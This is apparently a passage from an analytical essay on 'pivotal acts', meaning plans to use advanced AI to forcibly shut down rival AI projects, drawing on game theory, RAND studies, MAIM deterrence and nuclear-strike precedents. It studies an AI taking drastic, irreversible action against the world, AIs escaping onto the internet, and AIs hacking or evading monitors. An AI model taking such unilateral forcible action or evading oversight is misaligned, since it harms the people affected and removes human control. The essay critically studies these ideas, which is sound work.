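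These predictions come from one critic, who offered no data on organisations that had tried it. They are plausible, though, and they apply even to a group that would never carry out its plan, since rivals can't know that it wouldn't. The critic also reported that some people joke about melting every chip factory, and worried that such jokes could frighten outsiders.

The critic supported developing emergency shutdown tools that could destroy AI hardware without wider damage, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Humanity could use them if, for example, an AGI had escaped onto the internet or a country was developing one irresponsibly. But the critic opposed AI developers planning to build and use these tools themselves.

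The critic agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that someone must stop careless projects, but denied that the first developer must do it by force. A company would probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reached AGI, and it could show these to influential people who had doubted the danger. Those people could then help regulate the technology. One commenter described this as a trade-off in which a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa.

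Separating the tools from the developers would remove a serious conflict of interest, because the organisation that decides whether to disable a project would no longer be competing with it. But it wouldn't remove the fear of a first strike between countries. If the United States held the tools, China would still have to consider when the Americans might use them, and would not care much whether they belonged to a company or the army. An international body would be less threatening, if states could agree on one.

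### When holding back is also dangerous

The most serious reply to the critic is that a hostile AI would not respond to anyone's restraint. If attacking is easy and takes few resources, in the ways discussed earlier, then someone may have built a system that strikes first by the time outsiders have seen the evidence and written regulations. On this view, the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint is wrong, because restraint only postpones the attack.

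Suppose that if everyone holds back, a hostile system appears and wins with probability h, which makes every payoff zero. Restraint is then worth 10(1 − h). A pivotal act that completely removed the danger would be worth 8, so acting would be better whenever h was above 20%. Many people who favour pivotal acts think h is far higher than that.

The result depends heavily on how much danger the act removes. If it only halves h, it is worth 8(1 − h/2), and acting is better only when h is above a third. If it removes a tenth of the danger, h has to be above 71%. These figures assume that rivals don't respond. If the act, or rumours of it, caused them to race or strike, the act could increase the danger it was supposed to remove.

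The reply also supports the critic's shutdown tools as much as it supports a pivotal act by a developer, because it shows only that somebody may need to be able to stop a hostile project quickly. To show that a rival company must do this, its defenders would have to argue that no government or group of governments could be ready in time. Yudkowsky believes something close to this, but it is a claim about politics that the danger of AI does not establish.

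### States that threaten sabotage

A group preparing a pivotal act might also face states that had already decided to stop any such attempt. In 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by being ready to sabotage any project with that aim. Rivals might first interfere secretly with the project's training runs, and would ultimately damage its data centres physically. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

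In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney explains the argument that great powers would fear for their security and survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, so they would attack the computing and energy infrastructure needed to train it. A private laboratory with a plan to shut down every other project would presumably look at least as threatening to them.

For that laboratory, the main danger would come during preparation. In the earlier example, a 0.05% daily risk of discovery left the laboratory a 76% chance of completing its preparations. If states expected such an act and raised the daily risk to 0.5%, that chance would fall to about 6%, no matter how fast the act itself was.

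Several people have criticised MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He also sees no obvious point at which to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others.

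Poor detection could lead a state to attack the wrong projects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of the projects it watches are about to reach superintelligence, and that the warning signs appear in 90% of those projects and 10% of the rest. Only 32% of the projects that show the signs would then be dangerous, so if the state attacked them all, about two out of three attacks would hit the wrong target.

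Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible either, since neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also points out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. This is the fast-action reply again, but applied to the state that MAIM is supposed to deter. If he is right, a policy of sabotage gives states a reason to finish quickly and secretly.

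He worries most that both sides would constantly watch for signs of danger and be ready to start a war over ambiguous evidence. He notes that MAIM depends on the threat of attacking first, whereas under Cold War deterrence neither side could gain by attacking first because the other could retaliate after any attack.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the proposal against critics who suggested that states might lack the foresight to consider such aggressive measures. It answers that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, that military hackers are already employed to prepare attacks on an opponent's technology, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the importance of AI as American ones. It also rejects the complaint that threatening sabotage is coercive, arguing that a bid for dominance may itself count as an act of war, which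 would make sabotage self-defence.

That seems a good answer to whether states would prepare for sabotage. But a government that is ready to attack must still decide when an attack is justified, and Mazarr's objections are mostly about that decision. His own argument also has a weak point, because it relies on gradual progress. He admits that a single clear threshold, or even a widespread belief in one, could tempt governments to act violently. Most arguments for pivotal acts assume something much closer to a threshold than he does.

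A developer might instead use another method on the critic's list and threaten its rivals until they closed their projects. Schelling explains why making someone stop is harder than keeping them from starting. To keep someone from starting, the threatener can make the threat and wait. To make them stop, the threatener often has to begin doing harm and continue until they comply. He compares this to rocking a boat. Nobody believes a passenger who threatens to drown everyone on board, but they may believe one who is already rocking the boat.

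He suggests that such a threat could be a small, repeated chance of disaster, such as 1% for each week that the opponent refuses. The opponent must be able to comply before the total risk becomes too great. If a country needs 26 weeks to close its AI projects in a way that others can check, a risk of 1% per week adds up to about 23%. A faster AI would not help the side making the threat, because the time depends on how quickly the other country can comply.

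### How long a lead might last

How strongly rivals react also depends on what they think they would lose by coming second. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this as a race between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff A and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If either country speeds up, both payoffs fall by c to reflect the extra danger.

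If both choose the baseline pace, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If one speeds up alone, the slower country's chance of being first falls to x. The faster one can then expect (1 − x)A + xB − c, so it gains from speeding up when

**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c**

When this holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by speeding up, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at the baseline pace. When it doesn't hold, restraint is stable as long as each trusts the other to hold back. But if one country expects the other to speed up, it will speed up too. Abraham and colleagues therefore put great weight on ways to verify what each country is doing.

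The model contains no attacks, but it can illustrate how expecting one could affect the race. Suppose A is 10, B is 4, x is 0.3 and c is 1.5. The left side is then 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, which is less than c, so neither country gains by speeding up alone. If the winner is expected to use its AGI to shut down the loser's project, coming second is worth less. If B falls to 1, the left side rises to 1.8, which is greater than c, and both countries race. In this example, just expecting a pivotal act makes the race more dangerous.

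Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that choose repeatedly and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier the less likely AGI is to arrive in the next round, because the ordinary returns then matter more. With a 5% chance of AGI in each round, the advantage of winning has about one-nineteenth the weight of the ordinary returns. With a 50% chance, the two have equal weight.

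The model assumes that the countries are identical, that they agree about all the risks and benefits, and that exactly one of them will develop AGI. These assumptions are among its stated limitations, as is the absence of private companies. The model is better for showing which changes would encourage a race than for predicting whether China and the United States will have one.

Another RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), examines whether a lead would last. It simulates a leading and a following economy that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much computing hardware they have. The leader begins with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The gap may then close as the follower copies and invests, or it may widen because wider use improves the leader's AI and the profits pay for more hardware.

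The economies converged in only 20–24% of the simulations, and a longer initial advantage barely changed that share. But a longer advantage made very large gaps more common. With a three-month advantage, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years in 39–46% of the simulations, depending on how quickly investment adjusted. With a 24-month advantage, this happened in 58–62%. Rapid AI self-improvement could produce such a gap but wasn't necessary for it.

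These shares depend on the ranges from which Sytsma randomly drew the model's settings, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. The ranges are deliberately wide because nobody knows the right values. The model also assumes that AGI can perfectly replace human workers, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. It covers economic dominance, so it can't show whether a leader could disarm a rival.

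Still, governments may act on such possibilities. Sytsma finds that a follower can do much more to limit the leader's advantage while the gap is small. In his analysis the follower responds with economic measures, but a frightened government might decide to use force. The follower is tempted to strike early if leads grow by themselves, while a leader that expects its advantage to fade is tempted to use it soon.

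There is some evidence that beliefs like these lead to hasty decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. This is the pattern the critic predicted for AI developers, although the participants knew that nothing real depended on their advice.

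### What rivals can do to defeat speed

Rivals can protect themselves from a fast act without striking first, by making sure that it doesn't finish quickly or that it brings retaliation even if it finishes.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (RAND, April 2026), Frelinger and Mueller recommend the first of these to the United States. Their premise is that an all-out race is dangerous because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an opponent's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy is meant to ensure that the country avoids disaster and keeps its options open whoever gets there first, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The proposal rests on an analogy with what stabilised the nuclear rivalry of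 the Cold War, and nobody has tried it with AI.

Mazarr's alternative to MAIM is similar. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and support the promise with better intelligence and continued investment. Most of the protection would come from hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating important facilities, and from ensuring that an attacker would face retaliation.

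In the first-strike game, resilience can calm both sides. Suppose each side protects itself well enough that being struck is worth 3 instead of 0, and that striking a protected rival alone is worth only 6. Attacking a peaceful rival then yields 4 less than waiting, while attacking a hostile one yields only 1 more. The probability of a rival's attack above which striking is the better choice rises from one third to four-fifths, so each side could be fairly suspicious of the other and still prefer to wait.

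The measures differ in how they affect a pivotal act and the risk of a mistaken war. The table's ratings are mostly inferences from Schelling's and Mazarr's arguments.

| Measure | Effect on the length of the act | Effect on the risk of a mistaken war |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersing facilities | Lengthens execution, because there are more places to reach | Lowers it, because the owner can afford to wait |
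| Duplicating systems | Lengthens execution, and holding fails if one copy survives | Lowers it, though each copy is another that someone could steal |
| Hardening facilities | Lengthens preparation, and often execution | Lowers it |
| Hiding projects | Lengthens preparation, because the attacker must search | Could lower or raise it, because rivals may imagine the worst |
| Retaliation that can survive an attack, with people deciding | Little direct effect, but success becomes much more costly | Lowers it if the people have time to check |
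| Automatic retaliation | Little direct effect | Raises it, because a false alarm may be enough |

Rivals can easily make a two-day act impossible by dispersing their equipment. Suppose the operators can deal with five sites at a time and each takes ten hours. Twenty sites would take 40 hours, which fits within two days. If rivals spread the same equipment over 60 sites, the act would take five days. An AI that works entirely over networks might attack all 60 at once, but it couldn't reach any copies kept offline.

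Hiding is more likely to make rivals suspicious than the other protective measures are. Schelling argued that a country that isn't planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to see that for itself, since an enemy left guessing may attack out of fear. A secret data centre may be safe from a pivotal act, but anyone who discovers it has reason to wonder what else is hidden. Hiding the location of a spare copy, while admitting that the copy exists, would probably give most of the protection and cause less suspicion.

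Unlike all of these, retaliation doesn't try to stop the act and can come after it. In his 1960 magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling argued for nuclear forces that could survive an attack, so that nobody would have to rush the decision to use them. Commanders with such forces have time to find out what has happened, instead of having to respond to the first alarm before their forces are lost.

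That time may be essential after an attack by AI. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise about a global cyber attack by rogue AI agents, identifying the attacker proved a key requirement for the international response. Someone who retaliated within the first hour could easily hit the wrong country, especially if a private group were carrying out the act from a third country.

A rival that expects an attack to be over within an hour may decide that people are too slow to respond and let a machine retaliate for them. The threat would be very credible, because nobody could lose their nerve at the last moment. But the machine might retaliate by mistake. If the chance of that is 0.01% per day, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is about 31%. At 0.001% per day, the ten-year chance is still almost 4%, and the total risk would be higher if several countries built such machines,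 which they might.

Rivals would have less reason to take that risk if they were sure they could still retaliate after an attack. A group planning a pivotal act can't honestly assure them of this, because its plan works only if it removes their ability to respond. The faster and more complete rivals expect the act to be, the stronger the case for automatic retaliation looks to them.

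## Ask whether the prevention lasts

Suppose the plan in the earlier example works. Nobody interferes or retaliates, and every rival AI project has stopped by the end of 2 July 2031. The operators must then keep those projects stopped for ten years, until July 2041.

Those ten years extend well beyond how far ahead the operators could forecast politics. In June 2031, nobody can know who will govern the large countries in 2036, or what those governments will think of a group that wrecked their data centres. A fast act can finish before its forecasts become unreliable, but whether its result lasts still depends on events nobody could foresee.

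### Holding without a long forecast

A defender can answer that the operators don't need a ten-year forecast of which rival will start a project, or when. They could run a monitoring system that keeps looking for new projects and stops each one it finds. By the earlier rule on correction intervals, the time between checks plus the response time must be shorter than the time a rival needs to build something dangerous.

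This answer seems right in principle, but it asks a lot of the monitoring. Suppose a rival needs 180 days to build a dangerous system in secret, and the operators check every possible site every 30 days, with a 50% chance of noticing the project each time. It then has to escape six checks, and the chance of that is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If rivals make 20 attempts in ten years, there is a 27% chance that at least one succeeds. If better software cuts the building time to 90 days, a project has to escape only three checks, and the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds rises to 93%. (These numbers are invented, and they flatter the monitors, because a project hidden well enough to pass one check will probably pass the next.)

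The operators could restore the original odds by checking every 15 days, but they would have to check more and more often as long as building AI kept getting easier. The alternative would be to stop progress in chips and software everywhere, which Yudkowsky thinks any lasting halt requires. They would then have to police research as well as data centres.

They would also need the power to act on what they found. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) imagined an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that appeared to be running rogue AI. One commenter said such a device might amount to a missile with a small warhead, in which case a false alarm would mean firing one. He also asked what the system would do if it flagged a computer in China or Russia.

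Participants in the same discussion also argued about whether an AI could hack the monitors. The commenter, who knew a lot about hardware, said that engineers can already build systems that are effectively impossible to hack. These systems run fixed code on specialised chips, accept very few inputs, and compare the results of several separate computers. Another participant doubted that a detector of rogue AI could be built this way, because it would have to take in a lot of information from unsafe systems and analyse it with software that people constantly update, and anything that flexible is probably hackable. The first commenter thought the task was too vague to settle the question. The doubt seems reasonable, though, because a detector that nobody can update will eventually face an AI its designers didn't anticipate.

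The AI that runs the monitoring must also stay aligned for ten years, through updates and in situations that nobody tested. If the chance of a serious failure is 1% a year, the chance of at least one over the decade is almost 10%. The people in charge of the AI could also change, or hand it over to successors with other aims.

The operators need less power if governments see the monitoring as legitimate, because those governments will let inspectors in and enforce most of the rules themselves. Otherwise, the operators must watch and coerce governments for the whole ten years, and every intervention gives those governments another reason to resist.

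### What happened after attacks on nuclear programmes

Nobody has forcibly shut down the world's AI projects, so the closest evidence comes from attempts to stop countries from building nuclear weapons. In each of these three cases, the attackers carried out the operation, but the target kept or rebuilt its ability to continue the work.

| Attack | Time to carry out | Delay claimed | How the target reacted |
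|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Minutes of bombing | Supporters say it kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 | Started a secret weapons programme |
| Stuxnet, a computer worm used against Iran, exposed in 2010 | Months, in secret | From very little to about two years | Replaced the damaged machines and kept expanding |
| Israeli and US strikes on Iran, June 2025 | 12 days | From a few months to "many years" | Fired missiles within hours, then shut inspectors out |

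In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and found that the Osirak raid triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years after the raid, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Her assessment differs from that of the raid's supporters, including senior members of George W. Bush's administration, who thought it had spared the United States from facing a nuclear-armed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War.

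According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Iraq's main nuclear site after the raid. The article uses the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term "preventive war paradox" for a military success that makes the attacker less secure in the long run. It's hard to say how much time the raid gained. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, but that might have been true even without the raid if Iraq had no weapons programme in 1981.

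A pivotal act carried out over networks would resemble Stuxnet more than an air raid. Stuxnet made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, break down while their operators saw normal readings, and probably destroyed about a thousand. It relied on concealment instead of speed, and once engineers knew the cause they could remove it. Neither of the governments widely believed to be responsible has published an account, so every estimate of how long it delayed enrichment is uncertain.

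The strikes on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 are the most recent case, and the facts are still incomplete. Israel began bombing on 13 June and the United States joined on 21 June (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*). Seven American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri for the raid (Haboush, 2025, *US strikes degraded Iran’s nuclear program by one to two years*). Estimates of the delay soon conflicted. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency first put it at a few months, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission put it at many years. On 2 July, a Pentagon spokesman said it was one to two years.

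Later American estimates are closer to the low end. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) reports that before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months, and afterward in about nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added between three and nine months. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, partly to stop it from building a bomb, but the estimate was still the same in May.

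An estimate like this measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so it doesn't fall as time passes. In October 2026, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, as reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear work is peaceful* (2026). That is the best evidence that the strikes had a lasting effect.

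But the strikes also ended most of the monitoring that could confirm this. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that IAEA inspectors used to visit Iranian sites almost daily, but in November 2026 they still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States was offering a $20 million reward for information about the programme.

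Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day and the inspectors lost their chance. Seventeen months later the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

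Iran now refuses access to the damaged sites until the war has permanently ended and its other conditions are met. Members of parliament have also registered bills to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although Kommersant's *Iran's parliament is ready to leave the treaty* (2026) reports that they are waiting for a decision by the country's leaders. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to maintain a result through feedback, because the attackers could strike again whenever they chose but knew less about what to hit.

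### What the comparative studies found

Three cases are too few to support a general rule, but researchers have looked at more. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) describes a dataset of all strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941 and of known cases in which a country seriously considered a strike but held back. Fuhrmann and Kreps used it to study what leads countries to attack and when attacks work.

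Their study of consequences covers 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. They concluded that strikes are more useful than sceptics suggest but less productive than advocates claim. The peacetime attacks caused a modest delay. Wartime attacks were less successful, often because the attackers missed or didn't know where the important sites were. But only two attacks took place in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, so the finding that peacetime attacks worked better is based on very few cases.

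In both cases, the target had concentrated its facilities in one place. Iraq also depended on France, which refused to help its nuclear programme after the raid. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to be harder to set back because its sites were dispersed, some were possibly secret, and it had the skilled people to rebuild. The American estimates since 2025 fit that expectation fairly well, although Iran may have chosen not to rebuild yet.

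They also found that successful attacks came well before the target was close to having a bomb. International law gives an attacker the least justification at that early stage. A pivotal act would probably face the same problem, because it would be easiest while rival projects were still far from dangerous. Few people would then accept that it was necessary, so the operators would begin the holding phase with little legitimacy.

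Braut-Hegghammer proposes a related pattern in a policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). A country that has barely started a nuclear program may give up after an attack because rebuilding looks too expensive. One partway to producing its own nuclear fuel might give up or become more determined. One that has mastered the whole process may speed up, since it can rebuild quickly and now has a stronger reason to want a deterrent. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there is only about one case per category to support it. If it holds for AI, a pivotal act would most discourage small new projects and least discourage the leading laboratories, which are the most important to stop.

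She also warns that attacks can drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security. She proposes political engagement instead, citing the agreement that restrained North Korea from 1994 to 2000. That agreement didn't last either, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's enrichment has also collapsed.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

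A country that wants a bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which are heavy, scarce and hard to make. A trained AI system is easy to copy, and a rival with one surviving copy could resume work as soon as it had enough chips. But the largest systems need huge numbers of specialised chips from a few plants that take years to replace, so hardware might be a better target than anything in Iran's nuclear programme.

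Skill is hard to remove in both fields. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, said of Israel's killing of Iranian scientists that knowledge "can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." An aligned AI that respected the people it was trying to protect would not kill engineers, so many of those from the closed laboratories would still know how to start again.

The two kinds of attack also have different standards of success. Delaying Iran's bomb by six months could be worthwhile if diplomats used the time well, and one more nuclear-armed country would not necessarily be a catastrophe. Most people who argue for pivotal acts believe that a single hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. By that standard, an act that gained six months but left a copy somewhere would fail unless they could finish something decisive in that time.

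A defender of pivotal acts can fairly object that air raids test only the initial strike, since the attackers didn't stay to control the site in any of the three cases. The defender's best nuclear example is Iraq after 1991. UN inspectors dismantled the nuclear programme, and American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had never restarted it, which shows that monitoring can make prevention last for more than a decade. But the inspectors had a Security Council mandate and worked in a defeated country under severe sanctions, and the United States still invaded in 2003, partly because its leaders didn't believe the prevention had lasted.

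### Pressure inside the winning group

Even perfect control over rivals may not give the winners much time. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Cederborg argues that a group can remove all external pressure and still hurry because of its own internal politics.

His scenario makes very generous assumptions. A group keeps improving a method of enhancing human intelligence, giving each new version to only a quarter of its members as a precaution. The group builds a limited AI that uploads its members, gives them unlimited time to work, and permanently removes the threat from competing projects. The AI also keeps everyone calm and sane, and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. A majority of the group can vote to launch such an AI, which Cederborg calls a Sovereign AI, to reshape the world, and can also take away some members' votes.

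The trouble starts as follows:

1. The most recently enhanced members realise that the latest version of the method has changed their values.
2. If the others discover this, they may vote to disenfranchise them.
3. The changed members can influence the Sovereign AI only if the group launches it before that happens.
4. A popular proposal for its goal already exists, and nobody has found anything wrong with it.
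5. The changed members are the most capable people in the group, and probably very persuasive, so they may convince a majority to launch it without the long analysis everyone had planned.

The danger is an unnoticed flaw in the proposal. Cederborg argues that people who are good at giving an AI a chosen goal may still be bad at finding what is wrong with that goal, just as engineers who could put a man on the Moon might be bad at predicting how the landing would change society. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. In this version, delegates representing everyone would bargain over the outcome. He says this arrangement gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and that nobody noticed this for years.

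As Cederborg admits, the scenario has so many details that it is unlikely to happen as described. He only wants to show that something like it could happen, which is easy to do. The group could also protect itself by having the limited AI forbid any launch for a fixed period, even if the majority wanted one. But the group would have to choose the period before knowing how long the analysis would take, and the limited AI would have to refuse later requests to shorten it.

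His other example needs fewer assumptions. Suppose a large population controls the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign AI takes a two-thirds majority in a referendum. One side has enough votes but is slowly losing them. If its support is 70% and falls by half a percentage point a year, it has less than seven years to act, even if the ban on rivals would last a century. This version is much easier to believe because political parties rush laws through before elections for the same reason.

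Cederborg originally said in the post's title that a "Pivotal Act AI" might not buy much time. One commenter objected that an act isn't pivotal unless it buys ample time. Another replied that Arbital counts uploading fifty researchers as pivotal even though the researchers might fail, and the first commenter accepted this. Cederborg still changed the title because it implied that launching the limited AI was good, which he had meant to leave open.

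He then described a clearer case, in which an AI saves humanity from almost certain extinction by shutting down its competitors. A frantic political race to choose the next AI's goal begins immediately. The act could still be pivotal under Arbital's definition. Another participant pointed out that people may be unable to know in advance whether an act would be pivotal. This is a problem for a definition that depends on effects a billion years later. A person judging a proposal can avoid the dispute by asking who will control the time it buys, and what could make them want to use it early.

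### Reaching the same result by many hands

Critch argued that merely intending a forcible act does harm, but he still thinks humanity needs a large change of direction. He objects to getting all of it from a single person, institution or AI. If one laboratory imposed his AI immune system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. He would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed the parts and installed them in their own jurisdictions, even if the outcome were the same.

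He argues that this is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. It also avoids the fear and distrust that he expects a forcible plan to cause. A gradual process would also be easier to correct. If the first country to install the system had too many false alarms, the next could wait for a better version. Since each stage would begin with new information, nobody would need to forecast the whole process.

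A distributed process takes time and coordination. Critch claims only that it is safer and more practical than one group acting alone, not that humanity will succeed. If Yudkowsky is right that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first, a treaty that takes five years would come too late.

Countries can also leave an agreement. If ten countries take part and each has a 3% chance per year of leaving, the chance that all ten remain after five years is about 22%. An agreement can survive some departures, especially by countries with few chips, but perhaps not the departure of the United States or China.

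Yudkowsky objected that Critch's proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. These questions are fair, and Critch had deliberately set aside whether the immune system would be enough. But the same questions apply just as much to the monitoring that a single group would need after a pivotal act, and that group would have fewer willing partners.

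There were some attempts at coordination in 2026. An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, and in September Amodei published an essay proposing outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only one of the three steps that a company can take alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

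On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It has no legal force, and Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. These could be the start of a pivotal process, but none of the announced terms limits how quickly anyone may build a more capable system.
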